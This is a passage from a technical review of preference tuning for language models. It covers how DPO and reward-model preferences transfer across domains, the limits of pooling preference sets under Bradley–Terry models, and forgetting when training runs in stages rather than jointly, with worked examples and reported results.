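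Policies trained with DPO raise the same problem of interpretation. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on preferences about summaries of Reddit posts. An AI judge preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 89.9% of the time for Reddit posts, but only 58.1% of the time for news.

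The model already had a 29-point gap between Reddit and news before any of this training, so the 32-point gap after DPO is weak evidence that the preferences conflict. A better measure is how much DPO changed the result in each domain. After supervised fine-tuning on Reddit summaries, the model won 59.6% of comparisons on Reddit and 36.1% on news. DPO then added 30 points on Reddit and 22 on news, so most of what the model gained from Reddit's preferences carried over. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, reduced the gap to 3.8 points because the model did worse on Reddit than with DPO, while its news score was almost the same.

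Karouzos and colleagues also trained models on an engineering forum and tested them on a cooking forum. A general-purpose AI judge found almost no loss. When they told a judge to penalise answers that ignored the conventions of cooking advice, the win rate of the engineering-trained DPO model fell from 61.5% to 57.6%. Asked about the vegetables under a roast turkey, this model explained how they stop dripping fat from smoking and catching fire. The answer is reasonable, but it reads like an engineer's. A judge that isn't told a community's norms can miss a real difference, although the difference here was small.

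### Pooling two sets in one reward model

The most expensive check is to train one reward model on both sets and compare it with a separate model for each. To see what pooling can do, suppose that the response with a joke wins 70% of the time on a baking forum and 30% of the time in a medical chat, with the responses otherwise equal. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a win rate of *p* corresponds to a reward gap of

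$$\Delta r = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The true gaps are therefore +0.85 on the forum and −0.85 in the medical chat. If a reward model cannot tell the domains apart, it fits only the pooled win rate. Mixing the sets equally gives a win rate of 50% and a gap of 0, so the model learns to ignore jokes. With three forum pairs for every medical pair, the win rate is 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30% = 60%, and the gap is +0.41, which is too small for the forum and has the wrong sign for the medical chat.

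| Reward model | Mixture | Learned gap | Correct on forum pairs | Correct on medical pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the domain | Equal | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Ignores the domain | Three forum to one medical | +0.41 | 70% | 30% |
| Recognises the domain | Either | +0.85 on the forum, −0.85 in the chat | 70% | 70% |

Changing the mixture only changes which preference set the reward model fits worse. A reward model that recognises the domain from the prompt avoids this problem, and it does not have to recognise the domain perfectly. If one in ten of the prompts that look like forum questions is actually medical, the win rate across those ten is 66% and the learned gap is +0.66, which is still most of the true value.

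If a model trained on both preference sets matches models trained on each set separately, it has learned to apply the right standard to each prompt, at least on the test data. If it falls short, the standards may be incompatible, or the model may be too weak to tell the situations apart. Comparing models of several sizes helps distinguish these explanations.

Tanwar and Atanasova made this comparison with three sizes each of two families of small language models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2. They trained each model as a reward model on the helpful half of HH-RLHF, the harmless half, and both together, repeating each run three times for 54 runs in all. The smallest SmolLM2, with 135 million parameters, reached about 70% accuracy on either half alone but only 64.4% when trained and tested on both. The largest, with 1.7 billion parameters, reached 74.5% for helpfulness, 73.8% for harmlessness and 73.2%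 for both. Combining the halves therefore lowered accuracy by about six points in the smallest model and about one in the largest, which fits what Bai and colleagues found earlier, that larger preference models handle mixed data better. Size alone doesn't determine the loss, though, because the largest GPT-2 model still lost between four and seven points.

The mixed models did worse on many outside tests, including the one on refusing dangerous requests, where they chose correctly 41.6% of the time against 95.8% for the harmlessness models. But on XSTest, which contains both dangerous requests and innocent ones that sound dangerous, they were the only models that handled both:

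| Reward model | Correct when it should refuse | Correct when it should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless only | 98.7% | 5.8% |
| Helpful only | 11.5% | 91.4% |
| Mixed | 86.1% | 63.9% |

A specialist can score very highly on half of such a test by always refusing or always answering. The mixed models lost some accuracy on each half but averaged 75% overall, compared with about 52% for either specialist. Comparing a pooled model only with the best specialist on each test can make pooling look worse than it is.

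To look for the cause inside the models, Tanwar and Atanasova also identified the neurons (individual units in the network) most active on each kind of data, then switched them off. Without its most active neurons, a harmlessness model lost 12 points on safety tests and improved slightly on helpfulness tests. A helpfulness model lost 7 points on helpfulness tests and gained about 5 on safety tests. They conclude that these neurons promote one aim and often suppress the other.

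A simpler explanation for some of this is that switching off the neurons merely weakened the model's one strong preference. That would move accuracy towards 50% on two-choice tests, which happened on almost all of them. The helpfulness models had started far below 50% on many safety tests, so a move towards 50% would raise their scores.

The researchers' evidence about shared neurons is more specific to mixed training. About half of the important neurons were common to the helpful and harmless models, against 30% expected by chance. Switching off these shared neurons in the mixed models lowered safety scores by 10 points and helpfulness scores by 4.4, while switching off neurons specific to one aim lowered scores by about 1 point or less. The researchers also copied the shared neurons' activity from the helpful and harmless models into the mixed model. The two sources tended to push the mixed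 model in opposite directions on safety tests, but there was almost no pattern on helpfulness tests. This suggests that the two aims compete for some of the same parts of a small network, but the study doesn't show whether the same is true of large ones.

### When the prompt does not reveal the standard

Recognising a prompt's domain doesn't help when people judge responses to the same prompt by different standards. Several mathematical results describe the single reward function learned from their combined judgments.

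*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves that one Bradley–Terry model cannot in general represent a mixture of several. For example, suppose half of the judges give responses A, B and C rewards of 4, 2 and 0, and the other half are indifferent. Across all the judges, A beats B 69% of the time, and B beats C equally often. Each rate implies a reward gap of 0.80, so a single set of rewards would need a gap of 1.60 between A and C. But A beats C only 74% of the time, which implies a gap of 1.05.

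*MiCRo* (2025) proves that when preferences come from a mixture of groups, a single Bradley–Terry model has an error that no reward function can remove, so using a larger reward model does not solve the problem. The minimum error grows with the variance between the groups' choice probabilities.

The single reward still has a definite meaning. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that it ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a response beats an alternative from the data. Shirali and colleagues show that DPO's implicit reward gives the same ranking with enough data. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) traces the identity behind these results to Zermelo, who assumed that one Bradley–Terry model had produced all the choices.

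Borda count can favour a response that few people want most. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally common kinds of reader. One strongly prefers long summaries, one strongly prefers short summaries, and one slightly prefers medium ones:

| Reader | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers long | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Prefers short | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
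| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward, but DPO ranks it first because it beats each of the others in about 50.3% of comparisons. Each comparison records which summary the judge preferred, but not how strongly. Two sets with opposite preferences can therefore produce a compromise that serves neither well.

The ranking also depends on which responses the developer collected. In another of their examples, two responses are equally common in the data and a third is rare. Raising the third response's share from 2% to 4% reverses DPO's ranking of the other two, although nobody's preferences have changed. The effect remains even with unlimited comparisons.

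A developer also cannot reliably recover the separate standards afterwards. Shirali and colleagues prove that anonymous comparisons do not reveal the average reward across groups. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), identifying hidden types of annotator requires rankings of three or more responses, so pairwise labels are not enough. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) notes that a single Bradley–Terry model treats real differences between users as noise around a shared ranking.

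These results apply when the reward model's input does not indicate which standard the annotator used. When standards differ between domains, the developer usually knows which dataset each pair came from, and the prompt often indicates it too. Keeping the source of every pair, and the annotator's identity where possible, is therefore worthwhile even if the first model will not use them.

### Shared and domain-specific preferences

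Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) provide the strongest evidence that preferences carry over between domains. In *WorldPM*, they trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on votes from different forums and evaluated them on general tests. One model was trained only on votes from the mathematics forum of StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. The comparison also includes ArmoRM, an existing open reward model.

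| Training data | Votes in Chatbot Arena | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 55.1% | 77.0% | 60.7% |
| Quora | 60.2% | 69.0% | 60.9% |
| StackExchange | 62.8% | 84.4% | 72.5% |
| StackExchange, mathematics only | 62.9% | 83.3% | 75.0% |
| ArmoRM | 60.2% | 89.8% | 75.4% |

The mathematics model was about as good as the one trained on all of StackExchange, and it beat the Reddit model on every test. A forum's subject was a poor predictor of how useful its votes would be in other domains. Perhaps people who vote on mathematical answers reward correctness, relevance and completeness, which also matter in most other domains.

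This is compatible with the reversals found by comparing features across datasets. The reward in domain *d* can have a shared part and a domain-specific part:

$$r_d(x,y) = s(x,y) + u_d(x,y)$$

Suppose answering the question adds 2 to the reward everywhere, while a joke adds 0.85 on the baking forum and subtracts 0.85 in the medical chat. If one response answers the question with a joke and the other is serious but off-topic, the first has an advantage of 2.85 on the forum, where it wins about 95% of the time, and 1.15 in the chat, where it wins about 76% of the time. The same response is therefore preferred in both domains. If both responses answer the question and only one contains a joke, the joke is preferred on the forum and the serious response in the chat. A test with only the first kind of pair would show good transfer, while one with only the second kind would show conflict, although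 each domain's preferences are the same in both tests.

Results from larger training runs fit this account. WorldPM trained models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs from StackExchange. With more training, the models got steadily better at detecting answers that were well written but wrong or off-topic. The largest model also improved consistently on questions with a correct answer, such as mathematics and coding problems. But more data did not make any model better at predicting the subjective choices of Chatbot Arena's voters, HelpSteer2's annotators or GPT-4.

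Wang and colleagues suspect that part of the reason is a conflict over style. With more training, their models relied less on length and formatting, which some of the judges still rewarded. When the researchers adjusted for style, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion one on the human judgements, but more training data still did not help. The adjustment made little difference for HelpSteer2, so style cannot explain that result.

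The preferences that two domains share are useful for training even when the overlap is partial. With about 7,000 HelpSteer2 pairs as training data, starting from the 7-billion-parameter WorldPM model instead of an ordinary language model raised accuracy on a test of misleading answers from 78.9% to 86.6%. With about 800,000 pairs from another collection, the gain on the same test was only 2.3 points. General preference data therefore seems to help most when a developer has few labels for the new domain, but the developer still needs labels for the preferences specific to that domain.

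## What later training does to earlier preferences

The developer has to test the model on every preference set after every training stage, including sets it has not trained on yet, because a forecast of conflict between two sets does not show how much the model will forget.

### Measuring change across stages

When developers train a model with DPO in stages, they normally change the reference model at each stage. Every implicit reward therefore resets to zero as a stage begins, regardless of what the model has already learned. Developers can compare margins from different stages only if they measure them all against one fixed model, usually the one from before the first stage.

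Let *m*<sub>i,j</sub> be the score on set *j* after stage *i*, and *N* the number of sets. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LifeAlign*, use three standard summaries:

$$\text{Final average} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} m_{N,j}$$

$$\text{Average over stages} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} m_{k,j}$$

$$\text{Backward transfer} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j=1}^{N-1}\left(m_{N,j} - m_{j,j}\right)$$

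Suppose a model trains on three sets in turn and gets these scores:

| | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After stage 1 | 70 | | |
| After stage 2 | 62 | 75 | |
| After stage 3 | 60 | 71 | 80 |

The rows average 70, 68.5 and 70.3, so the final average is 70.3 and the average over stages is 69.6. Set 1 lost 10 points between its own stage and the end, and set 2 lost 4, so backward transfer, the average change, is −7.

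The full table is worth keeping because it shows when the damage happened. Set 1 lost 8 of its 10 points in stage 2. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports a real case in which ordinary staged training of Qwen3 lowered scores on earlier tasks by 37.1 points in total. Of that drop, 32.5 points came from one step, when training on medical exam questions damaged the model's school mathematics. The paper also uses a "forgetting measure", the gap between a task's best score and its final one. A set that goes from 70 to 76 and then to 60 has a backward transfer of −10 but a forgetting measure of 16.

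A model can score well on backward transfer because it learned little and so had little to forget. One method that Li and colleagues tested had a backward transfer of +1.85, compared with −13.36 for plain staged training, but its final average was lower, at 18.8 compared with 22.3.

### Eight runs of staged DPO

Bhandari and colleagues applied these ideas to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model that Meta had already tuned to follow instructions. They took two preference sets from each of four datasets and trained the model on one set and then the other, in both orders, which gave eight runs. Each stage was one pass through the data, with up to 9,000 pairs from HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, 7,000 from UltraFeedback and about 2,000 from HelpSteer2. After each stage, they tested the model on both preference sets, using 422 to 1,000 new pairs.

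Accuracy is the share of test pairs on which the model favours the chosen response more strongly than the base model did, so the base model scores 50% by definition. The table shows accuracy on the set that each run trained on first. The last column shows accuracy on that same set when the model trains only on the other one.

| Dataset | First set (measured) | Second set | After first set | After both | After second set only |
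|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | 67.0% | 61.4% | 41.1% |
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 66.1% | 55.4% | 38.1% |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity | Coherence | 86.1% | 80.1% | 45.3% |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence | Verbosity | 66.0% | 57.0% | 51.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | 95.6% | 95.9% | 73.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 67.3% | 57.4% | 51.4% |
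| UltraFeedback | Instruction following | Honesty | 85.1% | 87.8% | 85.8% |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty | Instruction following | 82.4% | 84.1% | 84.3% |

Five of the eight runs show forgetting. The largest loss was in HH-RLHF, where harmlessness training cut helpfulness accuracy from 66.1% to 55.4% and its mean margin by 69%, from 0.73 to 0.23. When helpfulness was trained second, harmlessness lost 24% of its margin. Both sets stayed above the base model, so the forgetting was partial.

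The reverse happened on UltraFeedback, where training on instruction following alone raised honesty to 84.3%, slightly more than training on honesty did. Honesty training was just as good for instruction following. The two sets seem to reflect nearly the same preference, which is plausible because GPT-4 rated the same responses for both. The second stage of training was therefore like another round of the first. Mean margins rose from 8.2 to 15.1 for instruction following and from 5.3 to 13.1 for honesty, while accuracy rose by about two points.

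Sampling error is about three points either way with 1,000 test pairs, and nearly five with the 422 pairs for coherence. The five losses, of 5.6 to 10.7 points, are probably real, but the gains of under three points may be noise. Bhandari and colleagues ran each order only once, so nobody knows how much the results would vary between training runs.

The last column of the table shows that part of the conflict in HH-RLHF exists before any second stage. Harmlessness training alone lowered helpfulness to 38.1%, well below the base model, and helpfulness training alone lowered harmlessness to 41.1%. Starting from a lower score also limited the second stage. Helpfulness training after harmlessness training gained 19.7 points, more than the 16.1 it gained from the base model, but reached only 57.8%.

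Coherence, and helpfulness in PKU-SafeRLHF, fell for some other reason. Training on the other set alone left them almost level with the base model, at 51.2% and 51.4%, so that set did not conflict with them on average. But training on it as a second stage lowered them by 9.0 and 9.9 points.

In all five runs with forgetting, the final accuracy lies between the accuracies from training on either set alone. A developer could therefore get a rough lower limit on final accuracy by training a copy of the base model on only the new set and testing it on the old ones, though five runs are too few to show that the pattern holds generally.

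### How accuracy can fall while the margin doubles

In PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness training lowered helpfulness accuracy from 67.3% to 57.4% and raised its mean margin from 0.62 to 1.23. Both can happen because accuracy only counts the pairs with a positive margin, while the mean also depends on how large each margin is. The ten pairs in this invented example behave in the same way:

| | Margins of the ten pairs | Accuracy | Mean margin |
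|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Seven at +1, three at −0.3 | 70% | 0.61 |
| After | Two at +8, four at +0.5, four at −1.5 | 60% | 1.20 |

Two pairs gained so much that they hide the losses on the others. Something similar probably happened in the experiment, because harmlessness training changed the model's probabilities far more than helpfulness training did. It raised the mean harmlessness margin by 11.9, whereas helpfulness training had produced a helpfulness margin of only 0.62. Harmlessness training alone produced a higher helpfulness margin, 0.76, but with an accuracy barely above 50%.

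A possible reason is that some of the more helpful answers in the dataset are also safer, while others are less safe. Harmlessness training would strongly favour the first kind and penalise the second, and these large changes would outweigh the small margins from helpfulness training. In a case like this, accuracy better shows how many preferences the model has kept.

### Which preferences change

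An average can also hide gains and losses that cancel. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, argue that recalling one fact does not make up for forgetting another. They therefore count answers that go from right to wrong after training separately from those that go from wrong to right. They also subtract the changes expected from chance. If a model guesses independently before and after training on questions with two options, about a quarter of its answers will go from right to wrong, even though it never knew them.

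Harmon and colleagues compared almost 30 trained models with the versions they started from. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, though larger for questions about culture. Overall, it was well below what many experiments on staged training had suggested. They tested knowledge and reasoning rather than preferences, but their models came from training pipelines in real use.

A preference can weaken without reversing, so Bhandari and colleagues tracked each pair's per-token margin, which leaves out the base model. They sorted the pairs into quarters by their margin after the first stage and measured each quarter's average change during the second stage. In this table, a positive number means that the preference grew stronger.

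| First set, then second | Pairs strengthened | Weakest quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Strongest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: harmlessness, helpfulness | 47.5% | −0.025 | −0.024 | +0.005 | −0.009 |
| HH-RLHF: helpfulness, harmlessness | 39.3% | 0.000 | −0.044 | −0.030 | −0.093 |
| HelpSteer2: verbosity, coherence | 60.9% | −0.011 | +0.005 | +0.016 | +0.083 |
| HelpSteer2: coherence, verbosity | 43.1% | +0.035 | +0.007 | −0.007 | −0.019 |
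| PKU-SafeRLHF: harmlessness, helpfulness | 71.8% | +0.032 | +0.055 | +0.084 | +0.151 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: helpfulness, harmlessness | 51.3% | +0.017 | 0.000 | +0.015 | +0.064 |
| UltraFeedback: instruction following, honesty | 80.8% | +0.106 | +0.104 | +0.240 | +0.805 |
| UltraFeedback: honesty, instruction following | 78.3% | +0.019 | +0.048 | +0.234 | +1.027 |

Harmlessness training weakened the model's strongest helpfulness preferences the most, so even a strong preference can be forgotten. In UltraFeedback, however, the strongest preferences gained the most.

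Sorting the pairs by preference strength explains some of the losses in the strongest quarter. A pair may land there partly by chance in the first stage, and such chance advantages tend to fade with further training. The coherence results fit this explanation, since the weakest quarter rose and the strongest fell. This effect cannot explain the results for UltraFeedback or the harmlessness pairs of PKU-SafeRLHF, where the gap between strong and weak preferences widened.

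The result for verbosity depends on the measure. The per-token margin grew in 60.9% of pairs, but accuracy against the base model fell from 86.1% to 80.1%. Response length probably explains the difference, because accuracy is based on a margin that sums log-probabilities over the whole response, and the chosen response in a verbosity pair is usually longer.

### Do the two sets pull in opposite directions?

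An obvious explanation for forgetting is that the two sets require opposite changes to the model's weights. The gradient of a loss is the direction in which changing the weights raises the loss fastest, and training takes a small step the opposite way. Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, derive the effect of one step on the old data:

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\, g_{\text{old}} \cdot g_{\text{new}} = -\eta\, \|g_{\text{old}}\|\,\|g_{\text{new}}\| \cos\theta$$

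Here η is the step size, *g*<sub>old</sub> and *g*<sub>new</sub> are the gradients of the two losses, and θ is the angle between them. When cos θ is 1, a small step on the new loss lowers the old loss as much as a step of that size can. When it is −1, the step raises the old loss as much as possible, and when it is 0, the gradients are perpendicular and the step leaves the old loss unchanged.

Bhandari and colleagues measured this cosine five to eight times during the second stage of each run, comparing the current training step's gradient with the gradient on a fixed small sample of pairs from the first set. The run averages ranged from −0.007 to +0.028, or angles between 90.4° and 88.4°. They read this as evidence against direct opposition, but call it only suggestive because it covers only the adapter's weights.

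Noise is the main reason for caution. A gradient from a small batch is only an estimate of the gradient over the whole dataset. In *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018), McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei define a noise scale, the variance of the gradient across single examples divided by the squared length of the true gradient. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, a study of reinforcement learning, show how such noise shrinks the cosine between an estimated gradient and a true one. When both gradients are estimates with independent noise, the shrinkage applies twice:

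$$\cos_{\text{measured}} \approx \frac{\cos_{\text{true}}}{\sqrt{1+\nu_1/B_1}\,\sqrt{1+\nu_2/B_2}}$$

Here ν is each gradient's noise scale and *B* is its batch size. If the noise in each gradient is ten times as large as the signal, each ν/*B* is 100 and the denominator is 101. A true cosine of −0.5, which is strong opposition, then measures about −0.005. Averaging more cosine readings does not solve the problem, because noise shrinks every one of them. The researcher needs larger batches or has to average the gradients before taking the cosine.

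Comparing two separate batches from a single preference set would provide a baseline for how bad the problem is. In the same illustration, their gradients would have a cosine of only about 0.01, although the true gradients are identical. Dividing −0.005 by 0.01 recovers the true cosine of −0.5. Bhandari and colleagues compared only gradients from different sets, so their measurements cannot be corrected this way. Work on other kinds of model suggests the baseline matters. In *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* (2023), the gradients of two examples were no better aligned than the gradients of two tasks.

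Two studies of language models give a sense of scale:

- In *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026), a training batch that included examples of a task had a cosine of just 0.08 with that task's own gradient, in a model with a billion parameters. Most of the batch was other text, so some of the shrinkage comes from dilution.
- Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, compared the gradient for a user's training data with the gradient for refusing harmful requests. The cosine was +0.02 when the user's data was harmless, −0.05 when a quarter of it was harmful, and −0.16 when all of it was.

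Training a model to answer harmful requests is nearly the opposite of training it to refuse them, yet the cosine Yi and colleagues detected was only −0.16, so real opposition can produce a small cosine. Even so, −0.16 is more than twenty times the size of −0.007, the most negative average that Bhandari and colleagues found. The Bhandari result therefore counts against opposition as strong as Yi and colleagues measured, unless DPO's gradients are much noisier, which is possible because preference pairs vary more than refusals do.

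A cosine of −0.007 is also small enough to look negligible, but it can still reflect a real relationship. According to *Orthogonalising gradients to speed up neural network optimisation* (2022), the cosine between two random vectors with *N* components is typically about 1/√*N* in magnitude. For the adapter's 83.9 million weights, that is about 0.0001, although the true chance level is probably higher because gradient noise concentrates in some directions. The effect of a small cosine also accumulates over hundreds of steps.

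A single cosine for the whole adapter can hide conflict within it. Yang and colleagues split the total into contributions from each weight while models learned new facts. In one model, the weights whose changes helped old answers contributed +1,626 and those whose changes harmed them contributed −2,979, leaving a total of only −1,353. For the same reason, *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) measures conflict separately in each attention head, a small unit that a model uses to relate words to each other.

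Yang and colleagues also found that the same model forgot more of the questions whose gradient products were more negative. Among the questions with negative products on a broad knowledge test, it forgot 38% of the most negative third and none of the least negative third. This seems to contradict the reading that opposing gradients play little part in forgetting, but the products also depend on the length of the gradients. Questions the model barely knew would have longer gradients, and it would forget them more easily whether or not the gradients opposed each other.

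Gradient cosines may also be unreliable for comparing the two HH-RLHF sets, which share 0.86% of their prompts. Zhang and Cheng (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning*, found that in models that predict properties of molecules, gradient cosines stopped reflecting how tasks were related when the tasks shared less than about 30% of their inputs. Results on molecules are only weak evidence about language models, though.

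Bhandari and colleagues' second test, which measured how far and in which direction the adapter moved, adds almost no evidence. The second stage moved the adapter by 4.5–16.1% of the length it had after the first stage, at nearly 90° to its position at that point. But half of an adapter's matrices start with random values, and with the usual settings these values alone have a length of about 48.9. The measured lengths were 48.8–49.4 in every run, whether the first stage had 58 updates or 875. The test therefore mainly compared the second stage's movement with the random starting values, and almost any movement would be perpendicular to those.

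### Drift, signal strength and lost exposure

If the gradients are close to perpendicular, forgetting needs another cause. One candidate is drift, in which training moves the weights in a seemingly harmless direction but gradually changes earlier behaviour. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, show how this could happen. They assume a model is at its best on some skill, such as refusing harmful requests, and that a few directions in weight space strongly affect that skill. Training on another task may start perpendicular to those directions, but its gradient changes as the weights move, and the training path can curve into those directions.

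Under these assumptions, movement into the sensitive directions grows with the square of training time, and the damage grows with the square of that movement. Early in training, damage therefore grows at least as fast as the fourth power of time, so doubling the time multiplies this lower bound by 16. A cosine measured at the start would not predict this damage.

The experimental support is partial. Springer and colleagues scored how much each of seven training datasets moved a model in its sensitive directions. When they trained all the weights, the score separated most of the dangerous datasets from the safe ones. With low-rank adapters, which Bhandari and colleagues used, the score did not clearly predict harm.

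Later training would damage an earlier preference most where the two preferences rely on the same parts of a model. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) identified the components important to two tasks, froze the shared ones, and trained the rest on the first task. In every case, performance on the second task was better than after ordinary training, by 2% to 84%. But freezing any part of a model limits how far it can change, so some of the benefit may not depend on which components were frozen.

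Helpfulness and harmlessness seem to overlap inside models. *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs* (2026) reports average angles of 64–72° between the directions for helpfulness and harmlessness in four models, compared with about 90° between those for harmlessness and honesty. An angle below 90° means the directions are partly aligned, so a change made for one quality is likely to affect the other. This overlap agrees with Tanwar and Atanasova's finding that reward models use many of the same neurons for helpfulness and harmlessness.

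Differences in signal strength may also explain why later training weakens some preferences more than others. Some datasets contrast responses so sharply that training on them changes the model substantially. In PKU-SafeRLHF, many harmlessness pairs contrast a refusal with a clearly unsafe answer. The harmlessness preference reached a margin of 14.1 and survived helpfulness training, while the much weaker helpfulness preference lost accuracy. Similarly, in HelpSteer2, verbosity lost 7% of its margin of 4.0, while coherence lost 22% of its margin of 0.9. Signal strength cannot be the whole explanation, because helpfulness and harmlessness began with similar margins in HH-RLHF, yet helpfulness lost a far larger share.

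Margin size also depends on how long the model trained. The UltraFeedback runs had 875 updates per stage and the HH-RLHF runs had about 281, so comparing margins between these datasets exaggerates any difference in the preferences.

The third possible explanation is that the model no longer sees the earlier pairs, since the second stage contains none of them. Li and colleagues found evidence for this when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a sequence of six tasks, first to imitate answers and then with DPO. Mixing stored examples from earlier tasks into later training, known as replay, improved average backward transfer from −13.36 to −4.46.

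Much of that gain came from two scores that measure how closely the model's wording matches a reference answer. When an AI judge rated answer quality, backward transfer improved only from −9.21 to −6.66. Replay would also help if drift or direct opposition caused the forgetting, because the old examples would counteract either. Its success shows that forgetting is partly avoidable but doesn't identify the cause.

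Training on one set alone helps to separate these explanations. Helpfulness fell to 38.1% when the model was trained only on harmlessness. Lost exposure to the first set cannot explain this fall, because there was no earlier stage. Either the preferred answers in the harmlessness pairs are less helpful, or the training eroded helpfulness that Meta had already built into the model. Lost exposure or drift better explains the fall in coherence, since verbosity training reduced coherence only when it followed coherence training. A useful control would be a second stage of equal length on unrelated preferences. If helpfulness fell just as far, the content of the harmlessness data would not be the cause.

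## Training together or in stages, and in what order

To avoid forgetting, a developer can train on all the preference sets jointly, mixing them in the same batches so that none disappears from the data. But every set and reward has to be ready at the start, and the same settings have to suit them all. Staged training lets the developer tune each stage separately and add sets as they arrive, but it risks forgetting and requires the developer to choose an order.

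Most direct comparisons of the two approaches use reinforcement learning instead of DPO, and they combine human preferences with skills that a program can check, such as mathematics. They are therefore only a rough guide to training on two sets of human judgements.

### What joint training requires

In joint reinforcement learning, the rewards must be on comparable scales. A program that checks maths answers may give 0 or 1, while a reward model may score chat answers anywhere from −10 to 10. If training used these numbers directly, chat would dominate. GRPO largely avoids the problem by comparing each response only with other responses to the same prompt. The model writes several responses, and each gets an advantage:

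$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Here *R*<sub>i</sub> is the reward of response *i*, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards for all responses to that prompt. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight maths answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. Multiplying every reward by ten would not change these advantages.

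Normalising the rewards still doesn't give the domains equal influence. When all eight answers to a maths problem are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A reward model almost never gives eight answers to a chat prompt the same score, so chat prompts nearly always contribute. Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared maths with chat in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* and found that the gradients can differ in size too.

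Domains also differ in the settings that suit them. One setting is temperature, which is how randomly the model picks its words during training. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA trained models in five reinforcement learning stages.

| Stage | What earns a reward | Longest response, in tokens | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | A high score from a reward model | 12K | 0.6 |
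| Instruction following | Meeting explicit constraints, such as a word limit | 8K–16K | 0.6 |
| Mathematics | The correct final answer | 24K–40K | 1.0 |
| Competitive programming | Passing every test | 44K–48K | 1.0 |
| Software engineering | Similarity to a human programmer's fix | 16K | 1.0 |

A joint run would have to compromise on these settings and would be slow. Checking one batch of programs took about 1,170 seconds, or 416 after the researchers ran the checks in parallel with other work. Checking maths answers is orders of magnitude faster, but in a mixed batch the maths would have to wait for the code checks to finish.

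### Maths and chat in both orders

Cai and colleagues trained two open models, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, on about 8,000 prompts from each of three domains: maths, general chat and instruction following. A correct maths answer earned a reward of 1, a reward model scored the chat responses, and the reward for instruction following was the share of constraints the response met. Each stage made two passes through its data, and the joint runs used the same total number of updates as the staged runs.

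The table shows their results for maths and chat on Qwen. Each score is an average of three tests. One of the chat tests, WildBench, is scored from −100 to 100, so a chat average can be negative.

| Training of Qwen | Maths | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Maths only | 61.3 | 3.3 |
| Chat only | 54.8 | 47.9 |
| Maths, then chat | 60.0 | 38.3 |
| Chat, then maths | 60.4 | 41.0 |
| Both in the same batches | 58.9 | 38.0 |

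The model forgot more chat than maths. A maths stage after chat training lowered the chat score from 47.9 to 41.0, while a chat stage after maths training lowered the maths score by only 1.3 points. Cai and colleagues also found what they call rigidity, where the model learned less in its second domain than it would have from a fresh start. Chat training reached 47.9 on its own but only 38.3 after maths. Maths showed little sign of rigidity, reaching 60.4 after chat and 61.3 alone. That 0.9-point gap may be noise, since doubling the length of maths-only training lowered the maths score by a full point.

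The researchers explain rigidity by entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

Entropy is 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely and 0.20 when the split is 95–5. A low-entropy model tends to write eight similar responses to a prompt, which gives GRPO few differences to learn from. Maths training usually lowered entropy and chat training raised it. A model that had already trained on maths had lower entropy on chat prompts than one trained on chat alone, while training on chat first raised entropy in the maths stage. Cai and colleagues therefore advise starting with domains that keep entropy high, which here means chat.

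This evidence is only a correlation, since the researchers did not hold entropy fixed while changing the order. On Qwen, the length of each stage mattered at least as much as the order. Four passes of chat followed by two of maths gave scores of 61.6 for maths and 47.2 for chat, close to the best single-domain results. Extending the maths stage to four passes cut the chat score to 40.3. That 6.9-point drop is larger than the 2.7-point gap between the two orders in the table.

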